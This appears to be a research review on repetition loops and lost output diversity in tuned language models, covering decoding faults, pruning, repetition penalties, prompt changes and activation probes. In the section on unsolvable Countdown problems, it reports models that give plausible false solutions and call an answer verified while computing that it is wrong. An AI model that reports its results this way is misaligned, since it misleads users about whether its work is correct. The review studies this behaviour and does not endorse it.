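The effect of size is also hard to isolate in tuned models. Developers may tune a larger model with different data, rewards or training lengths, and the larger model may fit the same narrow examples more closely. To separate these effects, researchers would have to tune several sizes of one base model in the same way and measure output diversity before and after tuning, preferably among good answers only.

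### Other differences between base and tuned outputs

Two models can differ in measured diversity because of how researchers sampled from them. The Olmo developers recommend a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.7 for the base model, but Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6 and 0.95 for all models. They found that the base model's embedding distance was 11% lower on average under the shared settings than under the recommended ones. This difference is small compared with the 62% fall after supervised fine-tuning, and using the recommended settings would have made the gap between the base and tuned models larger.

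The prompt can matter more. Tuned models usually receive requests in a chat format, while a base model may need a document to continue, so giving each model its usual format changes the prompt as well as the weights. Using one format for both isn't necessarily fair either, because the base model may not respond as the user intended. This could partly explain its 1.6% score on HumanEval.

Even within a single format, wording can greatly affect how varied a model's answers are. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers asked tuned models open survey questions 200 times at temperature 1 and measured the entropy of the answers in nats, where exp(entropy) gives the effective number of equally common answers. When they asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for its top policy priority, entropy was 2.08 nats (about 8 answers) with one fixed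 wording and 4.15 nats (about 63 answers) when they picked one of ten paraphrases each time. Changing only spaces and punctuation made almost no difference.

This doesn't mean that the model gives 63 different answers to any one version of the question. If each of ten wordings led to its own narrow set of answers, pooling them could raise entropy by as much as ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Paraphrasing slightly reduced entropy in one case, when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named the most important problem. But a base–tuned comparison that uses a single wording may partly measure how each model responds to that wording, so researchers should repeat the comparison with several wordings and report the results for each.

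Base and tuned models also differ in answer length. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that models explained their answers at greater length after instruction tuning in every pair and on every test. Two long explanations of the same subject may have more similar embeddings than two short ones. Karouzos and colleagues report that length doesn't predict diversity, but they compared averages for different tasks, so length could still matter when comparing a base model with a tuned model on the same task.

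Tuned models also tend to stay closer to the subject. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared eight pairs of models in conversation, and in all eight the tuned model's reply was closer in meaning to the previous turn. Replies that stay close to the same prompt tend to resemble one another. Some of a base model's extra variety may therefore come from wandering off the subject, and few users would mind losing that part.

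Mahapatra's training experiment shows that variety can mislead when researchers ignore quality. He trained four small models with different rewards for spreading their probabilities evenly. The strongest reward raised the share of distinct 4-grams from 0.28 to 0.80, but it also raised perplexity from 48 to 787, which means the model became far worse at predicting human text. Mahapatra considers this model the best of the four, arguing that perplexity doesn't measure the quality of generated text. Without a separate test of quality, it is at least as likely that much of the new variety is nonsense.

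## Changing the prompt and the decoding settings

Most people who come across repeated output can't compare checkpoints because they have only the finished model, often through a company's website or API. They can still easily reword the request, change the sampling settings and run the model again. If the repetition stops, the model may have been capable of a better output all along. But badly configured software may also have caused the repetition, so that is the first thing to check.

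### Ruling out decoding and serving faults

Tuned models learn from conversations in a fixed layout, called a chat template, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. If the program that runs the model uses a different template, or none, the model gets input unlike its tuning data. The program also has to recognise the token that ends the model's turn, or it will keep requesting text after the answer is complete.

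Other faults come from methods that reduce the memory or computation needed to run a model. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which slightly changes the model's probabilities. Caching keeps the intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the program doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. If a bug loses or mixes up those results, the model's predictions no longer match the text on the screen.

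| Fault | What it often looks like | Control run |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong chat template | The model continues the request instead of answering it, or writes both sides of a conversation | Build the prompt with the developer's own template and compare the tokens |
| Missing stop token | A complete answer, then restatements or an invented new question | Print the raw tokens, find the end marker and add it to the stop list |
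| Greedy decoding or low temperature | Identical answers, or loops that disappear under sampling | Use the developer's recommended settings with several random seeds |
| Quantisation or pruning | Loops that are much rarer in the original model | Run the original weights with the same prompts and settings |
| Cache error | Repetition that starts at a certain length, or only on a busy server | Process the same text without the cache and compare the next-token probabilities |

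These signs are only hints, since a model can also produce most of them when the software is working properly.

A template can change while the weights stay the same. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google. For three of the four models, they used two releases with identical weights but different template files. The difference didn't affect their text-only prompts, but a researcher who records only a model's name can't check whether a template difference affected theirs.

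They also ran the models in two programs, vLLM, which is built for speed, and Hugging Face Transformers, a common research library. They collected eight looping outputs from the largest model in vLLM, and two of these did not loop when rerun in Transformers. Small numerical differences can change one sampled token, and the text may then develop differently, so this result is not evidence of a bug in vLLM. If a model loops in half of its outputs, a single rerun has an even chance of not looping even when neither program has a fault. A control run therefore has to compare loop rates over many outputs.

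Users of a hosted service can't turn off its cache or load other weights. If the model is open, they can send the same prompts to another provider or run the developer's release themselves. If it is closed, they can only change the settings the company exposes.

### Pruned models

Lee and colleagues provide a well-documented case of compression causing loops. They compared a Llama model with two pruned versions, one missing parts of its layers (width pruning) and one missing some whole layers (depth pruning). The table gives the share of repetitive outputs.

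| Model | Greedy decoding | Top-p sampling, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.6% | 5.9% |
| Width pruned | 63.1% | 12.4% |
| Depth pruned | 63.7% | 15.4% |

Routine quality checks can miss this. Lee and colleagues note that perplexity and accuracy may hardly change after pruning. The pruned models were also fine-tuned on Alpaca to recover lost abilities, so comparing them with the original model does not isolate the effect of pruning. Fine-tuning on Alpaca greatly reduced repetition in Li and colleagues' Llama 2 experiment, so it is an unlikely cause here, but a cleaner control would give the original model the same fine-tuning.

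Lee and colleagues explain the increase by separating the chance of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. If R is the chance of entering and ρ is the highest chance of staying for one more token, then

chance of a loop that lasts ℓ more tokens ≤ R × ρ^ℓ

With ρ = 0.99, up to 37% of loops last another 100 tokens. With ρ = 0.95, at most 0.6% do. A small change in the probabilities can thus have a large effect on the loop rate, whether it comes from pruning, quantisation or a sampling setting. Under top-p sampling, the chance of staying is

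ρ = a ÷ (a + e)

where a is the total probability of the kept tokens that continue the loop and e is that of the kept tokens that leave it. Lee and colleagues argue that pruning shrinks e at points where the original model had several almost equally probable continuations.

The pruned networks were large enough to avoid most of these loops. After ordinary distillation from the original model, 7.3% of a pruned Llama-3.1-8B model's outputs were repetitive. Adding training on pairs of good and repetitive continuations, starting where a loop began, reduced this to 2.2%. It fell to 0.6% when the distillation also gave more weight to tokens the teacher predicted with high confidence.

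Lee and colleagues also tested how much repetition depends on the start of a loop. They generated 1,000 texts with the unpruned model and found where each loop began. They replaced two tokens at that point, choosing from the model's two most probable candidates, and let the model continue. The share of repetitive outputs fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under sampling.

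The greedy result is more convincing, because greedy decoding would have produced the same loop again without the replacement. Under sampling, some loops would have disappeared if the researchers had only drawn new tokens from the same point, and they report no control for this. The replacements were already probable continuations, so they gave the model little outside help. If a service accepts a partly written answer, an outsider can try something similar by changing a word or two just before the first repeat.

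### How a repetition penalty works

Many programs offer a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to appear again. A model first computes a score for every token, called a logit, and a token's probability is proportional to exp(score). With a penalty of r, the program changes the score z of each token that is already in the text:

- if z is positive, it becomes z ÷ r
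- if z is negative, it becomes z × r

In the standard version, the change is the same whether a token has appeared once or fifty times.

Suppose a model is writing a Rust program and has to choose between "writeln", a real command that it has used before, and "writable", which doesn't exist. Their scores are 10 and 8, and no other token is plausible.

| Penalty | Score of "writeln" | Score of "writable" | Probability of "writeln" | Probability of "writable" |
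|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (none) | 10 | 8 | 88% | 12% |
| 1.15 | 8.70 | 8 | 67% | 33% |
| 1.30 | 7.69 | 8 | 42% | 58% |

At a penalty of 1.30, the wrong command becomes more probable than the correct one. If "writable" had a score of 5 instead, "writeln" would still have a probability of 94% at that penalty. A model that strongly prefers the correct token can therefore still choose it at a penalty that causes another model to choose the wrong one.

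The effect also depends on the absolute size of the scores. Scores of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as 10 and 8, but a penalty of 1.30 leaves "writeln" at 82%. The same penalty can therefore be mild in one model and severe in another, even if both start with identical probabilities.

### The Gemma 4 penalty experiments

Gemma 4 models often loop when asked for long factual lists. When Lazaridis and colleagues asked the smallest one, E2B, for the 88 constellations, one output was mostly correct up to number 47 and then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41. Penalties of 1.15 or more reduced repetition in several cases, so the researchers checked whether the penalties had harmful side effects.

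They asked two of the models for a long Rust program that displays live statistics in a terminal, which requires repeating the same commands many times. They ran the prompt with 30 random seeds at each of three penalties and limited outputs to 4,096 tokens. E4B, the second-smallest model, had no trouble at 1.00 or 1.15. At 1.30, 22 of its 30 outputs reached the token limit, and at least 20 of those contained invented commands such as "writable!" or other invalid code. Its refusals also changed at this penalty, from "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus".

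The 31B model finished all 30 programs at every penalty. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the correct commands outscore the alternatives by a larger margin in this model, but they did not measure the margins. They used only one prompt and counted every program that ended on its own as a success, so they may have missed other errors.

The penalty didn't reliably solve the original problem either. The researchers recorded how each of 48 outputs ended, using three difficult lists and limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens.

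| Model and penalty | Tight loop | Soft loop | Reached the limit without either | Ended on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31B, 1.00 | 24 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, 1.15 | 4 | 9 | 17 | 18 |
| 26B, 1.00 | 17 | 0 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, 1.15 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 29 |

In the 31B model, the penalty removed 20 tight loops, but only two more outputs ended on their own. Soft loops and endless self-correction replaced the rest, so counting only exact repeats would have made the problem look nearly solved. In the 26B model, the same penalty doubled the number of outputs that ended on their own, although the table doesn't show whether their lists were correct.

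A repetition penalty lowers the score of a repeated token, regardless of why that token was probable. It can suppress a loop caused by a tendency to copy, by pruning or by a missing fact, so its success doesn't identify the cause. It can't supply a fact the model lacks, such as the title of an episode. Lazaridis and colleagues think missing facts may explain much of the remaining self-correction. Output produced with a penalty is evidence of ability only if it is correct and complete, which a loop detector can't check.

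### Chat templates and variety

Leaving out the chat template by accident is a fault, but doing so deliberately can serve as an experiment. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same requests with the full template and as plain text. They used nine tasks, including story endings, everyday questions and book recommendations, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9.

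Plain-text prompts gave more varied answers than templated prompts in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. On one set of story endings, the mean embedding distance for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 with plain text. Across 1,024 requests for a random news item, the templated prompt produced overwhelmingly science stories, while the plain prompt also produced sport, health and politics. Raising the temperature increased variety with both formats, but by less with the template.

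Two intermediate formats help show which part of the template mattered. One kept the layout but replaced the special markers with meaningless ones, and the other kept only plain words for "user" and "assistant". Both gave less variety than the bare request. Even a hint of a conversation therefore seems to reduce variety, and the effect does not depend on one special token.

The extra variety can come with worse answers. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on templated conversations and tested it with the template and with plain text. Without the template, its GSM8K score fell from 39% to 24% and its IFEval score from 31% to 16%, although its HumanEval score rose from 16% to 30%. They also sampled 32 answers to each of 805 general questions and used a reward model to pick the best. The templated answers won throughout, even though variety should help when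 only one of the 32 answers needs to be good. Some of the variety in the plain-text answers may therefore consist of poor or off-topic responses. Yun and colleagues did not measure variety among good answers alone.

A model fine-tuned on the same data without a template did well on the quality tests and was more varied than the templated model on most tasks. On one set of story endings, however, its distance was 0.40, closer to the templated model's 0.36 than to the 0.47 that the templated model reached with plain prompts. Part of the variety gained by dropping the template from the prompt may therefore come from the input being unfamiliar to the model.

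### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, keep the usual format and change the request. They ask for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. In their example, five separate requests for one joke all produced the same pun about coffee getting "mugged", while a single request for five jokes with probabilities produced five different jokes.

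*Verbalized Sampling* compared its prompt with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list, keeping the total number of answers equal. The models included versions of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Claude, Llama and Qwen. In creative writing, the new prompt gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for single answers, and human ratings were 25.7% higher. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. The paper reports no loss of factual accuracy or safety, and larger gains in more capable models. Quality fell when a prompt asked for too many answers at once, so the researchers kept the lists short.

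One explanation is that a collapsed model still gives the most typical response, but which response is typical depends on the request. When the request is for one joke, the most typical response is a very common joke. A request for jokes with probabilities resembles a request to describe a whole range of jokes, so the typical response is varied.

This doesn't make the model's single answers more varied. To give a café owner one name, a program still has to pick one of the five at random. If it always took the first, and the first was always "The Salty Anchor", every owner would still get that name.

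### The preference for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues designed the prompt because they attribute much of mode collapse to raters' preference for familiar wording. The strength of that preference is α in the earlier reward formula, under which training raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β.

To measure α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the response to which a base model assigned the higher probability also had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

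The analysis uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one response to another are exp(difference in reward). An α of 0.57 means that raters prefer a response 64% of the time when its average log-probability per token is 1 higher than the other's and the two are otherwise equal.

But a clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful than a clumsy one that is equally correct, so part of the measured preference may be a reasonable preference for good writing.

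Answer length makes it harder to say how much collapse the preference causes. Zhang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. In a 100-token answer, the total is 100 times the average, so a weight of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the total. With β = 0.1, the power is then about 1.06, rather than the 6.7 that results from putting 0.57 directly into the formula. A power of 1.06 can still matter for long answers, because their probabilities may differ enormously, but the measurement doesn't establish sharpening as strong as a power of 6.7 would produce.

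Raters' preferences also can't directly explain collapse that occurs before preference training, as in the Think branch of Olmo 3, which lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning. Collapse doesn't always happen. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and dataset, answers can instead be more varied than the texts they should resemble, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much variety.

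### Later tests of Verbalized Sampling

Asking for a probability distribution increased variety much more in a test with airports than in creative writing. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared 300 separate requests for one travel destination with a single request for a distribution over destinations. The 300 requests produced two different destinations, and the single request produced 35. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 didn't close the gap.

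Asking for probabilities may add little to asking for many answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling performed about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all possible answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% and a version with probabilities covered 87.2%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

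Prompting also does not recover all the lost variety. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) tested a method that returns some of a tuned model's layers to their state before tuning. It reports that these models were still the most varied when every model in the comparison received a Verbalized Sampling prompt.

### What a change of prompt can establish

If a new prompt produces many good answers without supplying them itself, the model already had the ability to produce them. If a model lists 35 destinations in one response, limited knowledge of destinations can't explain why it named only two across 300 responses.

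Some prompts supply the variety themselves. *Lost in the Request* (2026) describes a system that rewrites sentences from emails. When asked for one rewrite at a time, the model kept using the same stock opening. The researchers then requested six rewrites at once, assigned each a different framing from a prepared menu, and had a program choose the one with the least-used opening. This shows that the model can follow six instructions, but much of the difference between the rewrites came from the menu and the program. A useful control is to request six rewrites without the menu.

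The recognition condition is harder to meet. Asking for five answers tells the model that variety is wanted, so it can't test whether the model could have inferred this from a request for one. *CogGym* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It compared human answers in psychology experiments with ten separate answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and with the model's description of how people's answers would be spread. On text tasks, the median divergence from the human spread was 0.29 for the separate answers and 0.11 for the description. Part of this gap exists because ten answers are too few to reproduce a spread accurately. The model evidently has some information about which questions people answer differently, but this doesn't show that it can recognize when a user wants varied answers.

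Yun and colleagues tested prompts that explicitly ask for creativity. Under the chat template, telling a small Llama model to be creative raised the distance between its story endings only from 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.38 for the plain prompt. For book recommendations, variety fell by more than half. If the outputs were similar only because the prompt hadn't made clear that variety was wanted, the instruction should have helped more. However, a model can follow "be creative" by giving everyone the same unusual story. A better test would use a prompt stating that many people are asking the same question and that each should get a different answer.

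If rewording a prompt doesn't stop the repetition, that shows little about the cause, because another change may still work. Lazaridis and colleagues reworded four of their list prompts and ran them with new random seeds. The four original Gemma 4 models looped in 46 of 256 outputs, compared with 51 of 256 for the first wording. But turning off the written reasoning, which also needs no access to the weights, reduced the 31B model's loops from 13 of 48 outputs to none on the reworded prompts and two new ones. E4B showed the opposite effect on one prompt, which asked for the episodes of the television series *Firefly*. It looped in seven of eight outputs without reasoning and in four of eight with it.

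Changing the subject of the list was more informative than changing the wording. The two new prompts asked for the 50 US states and the 118 chemical elements, and none of the 128 outputs from the original models looped. The list of elements is longer than the list of constellations and far longer than the list of 14 *Firefly* episodes, so length alone can't explain the loops. Missing or uncertain facts are a more likely explanation, which would make the failure to complete the constellation and episode lists a capability limit. The models could still have stopped and said which entries they did not know, but none of these prompts tested whether they would.

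## Probes of what the model represents while it repeats

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look directly for the information it had while it was repeating itself, which changing the prompt doesn't show. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called an activation or hidden state, and passes it to the next layer.

Suppose a model writing a story has repeated "the lamp turned" fifty times. If its activations still represented the next event, it could probably have moved on. If they represented that the text was repeating, or that the user had asked for a story, the model might be able to detect that the repetition is unwanted.

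### How the methods work

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They label some texts, for example as looping or healthy, and collect the activation h for each token. They then fit one weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant b, so that

score = w · h + b

is high for loops and low for healthy text. The expression w · h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. With two numbers per activation, weights of 2 and −1 and b = −0.5, the activation (1, 0.5) scores 1 and (0.2, 0.8) scores −0.9. The researchers then test the probe on new texts. A probe learns whatever separates the labels, so if the looping texts are also longer, it may learn to recognise length.

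The logit lens needs no training. At its last layer, a model compares the activation with an output vector for every token, and the closeness of the match gives the token's score. The logit lens makes the same comparison with an activation from an earlier layer:

scores at layer ℓ = W × norm(h at layer ℓ)

where W contains the output vectors and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. The result shows which tokens the model would favour if it had to choose at that layer, as Oliver's Notes' *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens* explains. In the lighthouse loop, the lens might favour "went" in the middle layers and "turned" only in the last few. That would suggest that the model had another continuation available and that its later layers overrode it.

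*interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the logit lens, warns that the lens shows only some of the information in the activations. The lens can also misread early layers, which may encode information differently from the last layer. Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, calls this representational drift. The tuned lens reduces the problem by training a small correction for each layer. However, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that a trained lens can score well just by predicting common tokens such as commas and spaces. A lens also reads one token at a time, so it is better at finding a one-word answer than an argument that takes a paragraph.

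A sparse autoencoder splits activations into features that nobody has chosen in advance. It is a small network that computes a list of features f from an activation h, then tries to rebuild the activation from them:

f = max(0, A h + a)

ĥ = B f + b

Training adjusts A, B, a and b to minimise

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × Σ fᵢ

The first term keeps the rebuilt activation ĥ close to the original. The second pushes most features to zero, so only a few describe each activation. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts in which it is active. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* explores features that the company found this way at an intermediate layer of Llama.

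A researcher might find a feature that is active throughout the lighthouse loop and label it "repeated phrase". To check the label, they would also need to test whether the feature is active in song refrains, program code and long texts without repetition. A feature that is active in both loops and refrains may indicate repetition, but it doesn't indicate whether the user wants it.

### Inside a looping model

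Duan and colleagues studied the activations of two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B, mainly as they looped on LoopBench. GPT-5 wrote 100 problems for each of the benchmark's seven tasks: square roots, long division, Newton's iteration (which improves a numerical estimate step by step), the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, path planning and logical paradoxes. The models are instructed to give every step, and the arithmetic problems require at most 500 digits, which helps distinguish a long calculation from an endless one.

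When a loop began, the probability of the most likely token rose sharply. After several cycles, the activations for the same token in successive cycles, such as "But" at the start of a paragraph, had a cosine similarity of nearly 1 and a distance of nearly 0. Nearly identical activations produce nearly identical probabilities, so each cycle makes another one likely.

The activations also showed the content repeating before the wording did. Duan and colleagues averaged the final-layer activations over each sentence and grouped the averages into 200 clusters of similar sentences. In a looping output from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, sentences with different wording began to cycle through the same clusters well before any sentence recurred word for word. This suggests that a tight loop can begin as a doom loop.

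Just before exact repetition, the models began many sentences with words like "But" and "Wait". Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping outputs with 50 others and found that both the number of these words and the attention they received peaked at this point. The comparison can't establish their conclusion that this attention is a key driver of sentence loops, because a model stuck for any reason will probably write "Wait" more often, and more copies of the word will attract more total attention. Loops of digits started differently, when a calculation such as a long decimal expansion filled the recent text with repeated digits.

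Attention helped explain why a loop continued once it had started. For each new token, the model gave most weight to the beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens. When the recent tokens are all copies of one sentence, the model mostly attends to those copies, and the probability of another copy rises. This could be the mechanism behind the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured in output probabilities.

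Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between a model's size and its loop rate, and suggest that loops come from how models generate text rather than from limited capacity. Among the R1-Distill-Qwen models, the rate did fall with size, from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 56% at 14 billion and 50% at 32 billion. The Qwen3 models showed no consistent trend, looping in 29%, 27% and 31% of cases at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. A similar loop rate doesn't show that the smaller models could have solved the problems.

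### Warning before a loop or detection after it

Duan and colleagues trained a linear probe and two nonlinear classifiers to tell looping text from normal text in two models from their activations. All three were at least 99% accurate on both models. This does not establish that the models register that they are looping, because the activations depend on the text, which already contains the repetition. De Negri and colleagues found in three other models that a simple rule that counts recently repeated tokens can also separate looping from healthy responses almost perfectly. A harder test is whether probes can predict a loop from activations before it starts.

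Duan and colleagues tried this with a method called cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The linear probe gives each sentence i a score xᵢ, and the program keeps a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in normal outputs. If r = −1 and three consecutive sentences score 0.5, −2 and −1.5, the total rises to 1.5, then falls to 0.5 and 0. If the scores are instead 0.5, 0.3 and 1, the total rises to 1.5, 2.8 and 4.8. The program raises an alarm only when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences, so one odd sentence does not trigger it.

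The evaluation covered eight models with greedy decoding, using about equal numbers of looping and non-looping outputs. Depending on the model, the method detected 64% to 76% of loops early, on average 1,306 to 1,872 tokens before the repetition, and raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of non-looping outputs. Raising the alarm after a single high total increased early detection to 72% to 86% and false alarms to 40% to 62%.

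Such false alarm rates matter more when loops are rare. Suppose 80 of 1,000 outputs loop. A method with a 74% early detection rate and a 24% false alarm rate would warn of about 59 loops and raise false alarms on about 221 outputs that don't loop.

De Negri and colleagues designed their study to distinguish warning of a loop from detecting one. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from Apertus-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9. Loops occurred in 3.2%, 7.8% and 8.6% of the main test responses, respectively. Claude Sonnet 5 marked the onset of each loop, and a human reviewer checked it. The onset is the first token of the first cycle, so it comes before any repetition is visible.

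They trained linear probes to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset of a loop. They then chose each probe's alarm threshold on separate validation data, so that at most 5% of healthy responses would raise an alarm. For comparison, they applied the same procedure to rules that count repeated text and to alarms that go off at random. The table includes only loops that raised an alarm and shows how often the first alarm came before the onset.

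| Model | Probe | Best text rule | Random alarms | Probe's median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 66% | 30% | 25% | 172 tokens before the onset |
| Llama | 59% | 36% | 34% | 137 tokens before the onset |
| Mistral | 26% | 20% | 17% | 108 tokens after the onset |

The probes caught nearly all the loops, while the random alarms caught only about a third. In Apertus and Llama, the share of tokens that the probes flagged was also about three times as high in the 256 tokens before the onset as in earlier text, while in Mistral it was slightly lower. The activations of Apertus and Llama thus seem to contain some information about an approaching loop, but in Mistral the probes found no clear sign of one until it began.

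AUROC, a common measure of classifiers, would not have shown this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen looping response scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All three probes had an AUROC above 0.99. So did a rule that only checked whether the response had reached the 4,096-token limit, even though that rule can never give advance warning because it fires on the last token.

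The early signal did not always carry over to new kinds of prompt. On programming and medical questions, which were kept out of training, the share of first alarms that came before the loop began fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. Part of the signal may also reflect response length. In Apertus and Llama, loops usually start after most healthy responses have ended, and the probes also flagged more tokens in healthy responses as these got longer.

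The researchers also trained probes together with small changes to the layers below them. In Apertus, these probes flagged 52% of the 256 tokens before the onset, up from 19%, but the share of first alarms that came before the onset rose only from 66% to 70%. Many of the extra flags fell long before the loop. Because these probes read altered activations, they are less direct evidence of what the original model represents.

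The two studies' lead times are not directly comparable because Duan and colleagues studied mostly reasoning models, which write much longer texts, and accepted around five times as many false alarms. They also required only that an alarm come before a rule-based detector flagged repetition. De Negri and colleagues point out that placing the onset of repetition later makes every alarm look earlier.

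### The seahorse emoji

Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has no seahorse emoji, but many models have answered that it does. Futurism's *In Its Confusion* reports that when a reporter asked Claude Sonnet 4, it answered yes and produced a unicorn, then wrote "Wait, no – that's a unicorn" and produced a wave. Some models repeat this pattern for a long time, which makes it a doom loop.

Theia Vogel used the logit lens to investigate these loops in 2025. As quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji*, she suggests that models may treat the emoji as real because many people in their training data believe it exists, and that they may also generalise from the many other sea animals in Unicode. A proposed seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Vogel also compares the belief to the Mandela effect, in which many people share a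 false memory.

*Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang's explanation of what happens at the output. To write any token, a model has to build an activation similar to that token's output vector. For a seahorse emoji, it combines something like "seahorse" with something like "emoji". No token matches that combination, so the last step selects a similar one.

A small example with three numbers, standing for "sea", "horse" and "emoji", shows how. Suppose the model's activation is (1, 0.8, 1.5). Multiplying it by each output vector gives these scores:

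| Output | Output vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2.5 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 2.3 |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 1.8 |
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | (1, 1, 1) | 3.3 |

The model outputs the fish emoji because the emoji that would match best doesn't exist. Once the fish is in the text, the model can compare it with the intended emoji and correct itself. If the model still represents the intended emoji as real, it builds a similar activation and outputs another near match.

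The first wrong emoji is best classed as a capability limit, because the model lacks a fact and no change to its behaviour could produce a token that doesn't exist. The correct response is to say that there is no such emoji, so the repeated attempts need to be classed separately. The model's corrections show that it can recognise each wrong emoji, but not that it can work out why every attempt fails.

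Other models show that the right answer can be learned. Google's AI Mode answered the same reporter correctly. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also answered correctly in Opper's undated comparison, *is there a seahorse emoji and if so show it*. In that comparison, Mistral Large offered a shark, an octopus and a blowfish, and still concluded that the emoji exists. But one model's success doesn't show that another has the same knowledge.

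To test whether a model that keeps trying to produce a seahorse emoji has learned that none exists, researchers could ask it in a new conversation whether each of several sea animals has an emoji, without asking it to produce any. If it answers that there is no seahorse emoji, an alignment failure becomes a more plausible explanation for its repeated attempts. If it answers that there is one, the same gap in its knowledge probably caused both the first wrong emoji and the repeated attempts.

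### Problems that a model cannot solve

A loop on a hard problem would look more like an alignment failure if the model could detect that it wasn't going to solve the problem and carried on anyway. *Knowing When to Quit* provides behavioural evidence on this, but it sampled answers without reading activations, so it can't show whether models internally separate solvable problems from unsolvable ones.

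Its main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine three to eight given numbers to reach a target. Without special instructions, the five models tested almost never admitted failure, although Qwen3-8B got more than 65% of the eight-number problems wrong. However, a later table in the same paper lists a refusal rate of 13.9% for Qwen3-8B.

The researchers then told the models to admit when they could not solve a problem. As the problems got harder, Qwen3-32B went from declining 100% of the unsolvable ones to about 30%, and from declining 0% of the solvable ones to about 10%. Even on hard problems, it was about three times as likely to decline an unsolvable problem as a solvable one. Its decisions must depend on some information about its chances of success, but that information could be as simple as a long list of failed attempts in its own text.

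Between 57% and 68% of failures were false solutions that looked plausible, and in another 30% to 40% the model kept proposing new combinations. The share of failures in which the model repeated the same steps in a loop fell from 13% to 2% as the problems got harder. The total number of failures rose, so the number of responses with loops did not necessarily fall.

In one output, the model had to reach 151 and wrote "Still not 151" right after an expression it had labelled as final, correct and verified. The output alone shows, without a probe, that the model had computed that the answer was wrong. It kept offering answers anyway, which the researchers describe as a disconnect between detecting errors and controlling the output.

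They then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, and turned failed attempts into examples of refusals. The share of its failures that were wrong answers rather than refusals fell from 65.5% to 7.0%, while its accuracy hardly changed (59.7% to 61.0%). On Sudoku, which the training did not include, the share fell from 89% to 43%. Much of the original behaviour was therefore not a necessary result of the model's limited ability at Countdown. The training may have taught the model to judge its chances, or to act on a judgement it could already make.

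A probe trained on the original model's activations to predict whether the model will solve a problem could help to separate these explanations. Researchers could compare only problems with equally many numbers, because otherwise the probe could base its predictions on that count. The nearest existing result is weak. De Negri and colleagues report that Oladri, Jawahar and Mohamed (2026) used probes to predict whether a reasoning model would run out of tokens, with an AUROC of only 0.61 on one model.

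### Information that the model may not use

The standard objection to probes is that a model may not use the information they find. Activations contain a lot of information about a text, such as its language, length and subject, much of which may not affect the next token. A probe is also trained on labels that researchers supply, so it may learn to compute something that the model itself never computes.

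Control tasks address part of this objection. Researchers keep the activations and the type of probe but replace the labels with arbitrary ones, for example by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label of 0 or 1. Because these labels are arbitrary, a probe can predict them well only by memorising them. If a probe is 95% accurate on the real labels and 90% accurate on the random ones, most of its success may come from memorisation, but if its accuracy on the random ones is only 55%, the activations probably make the real distinction easy to read.

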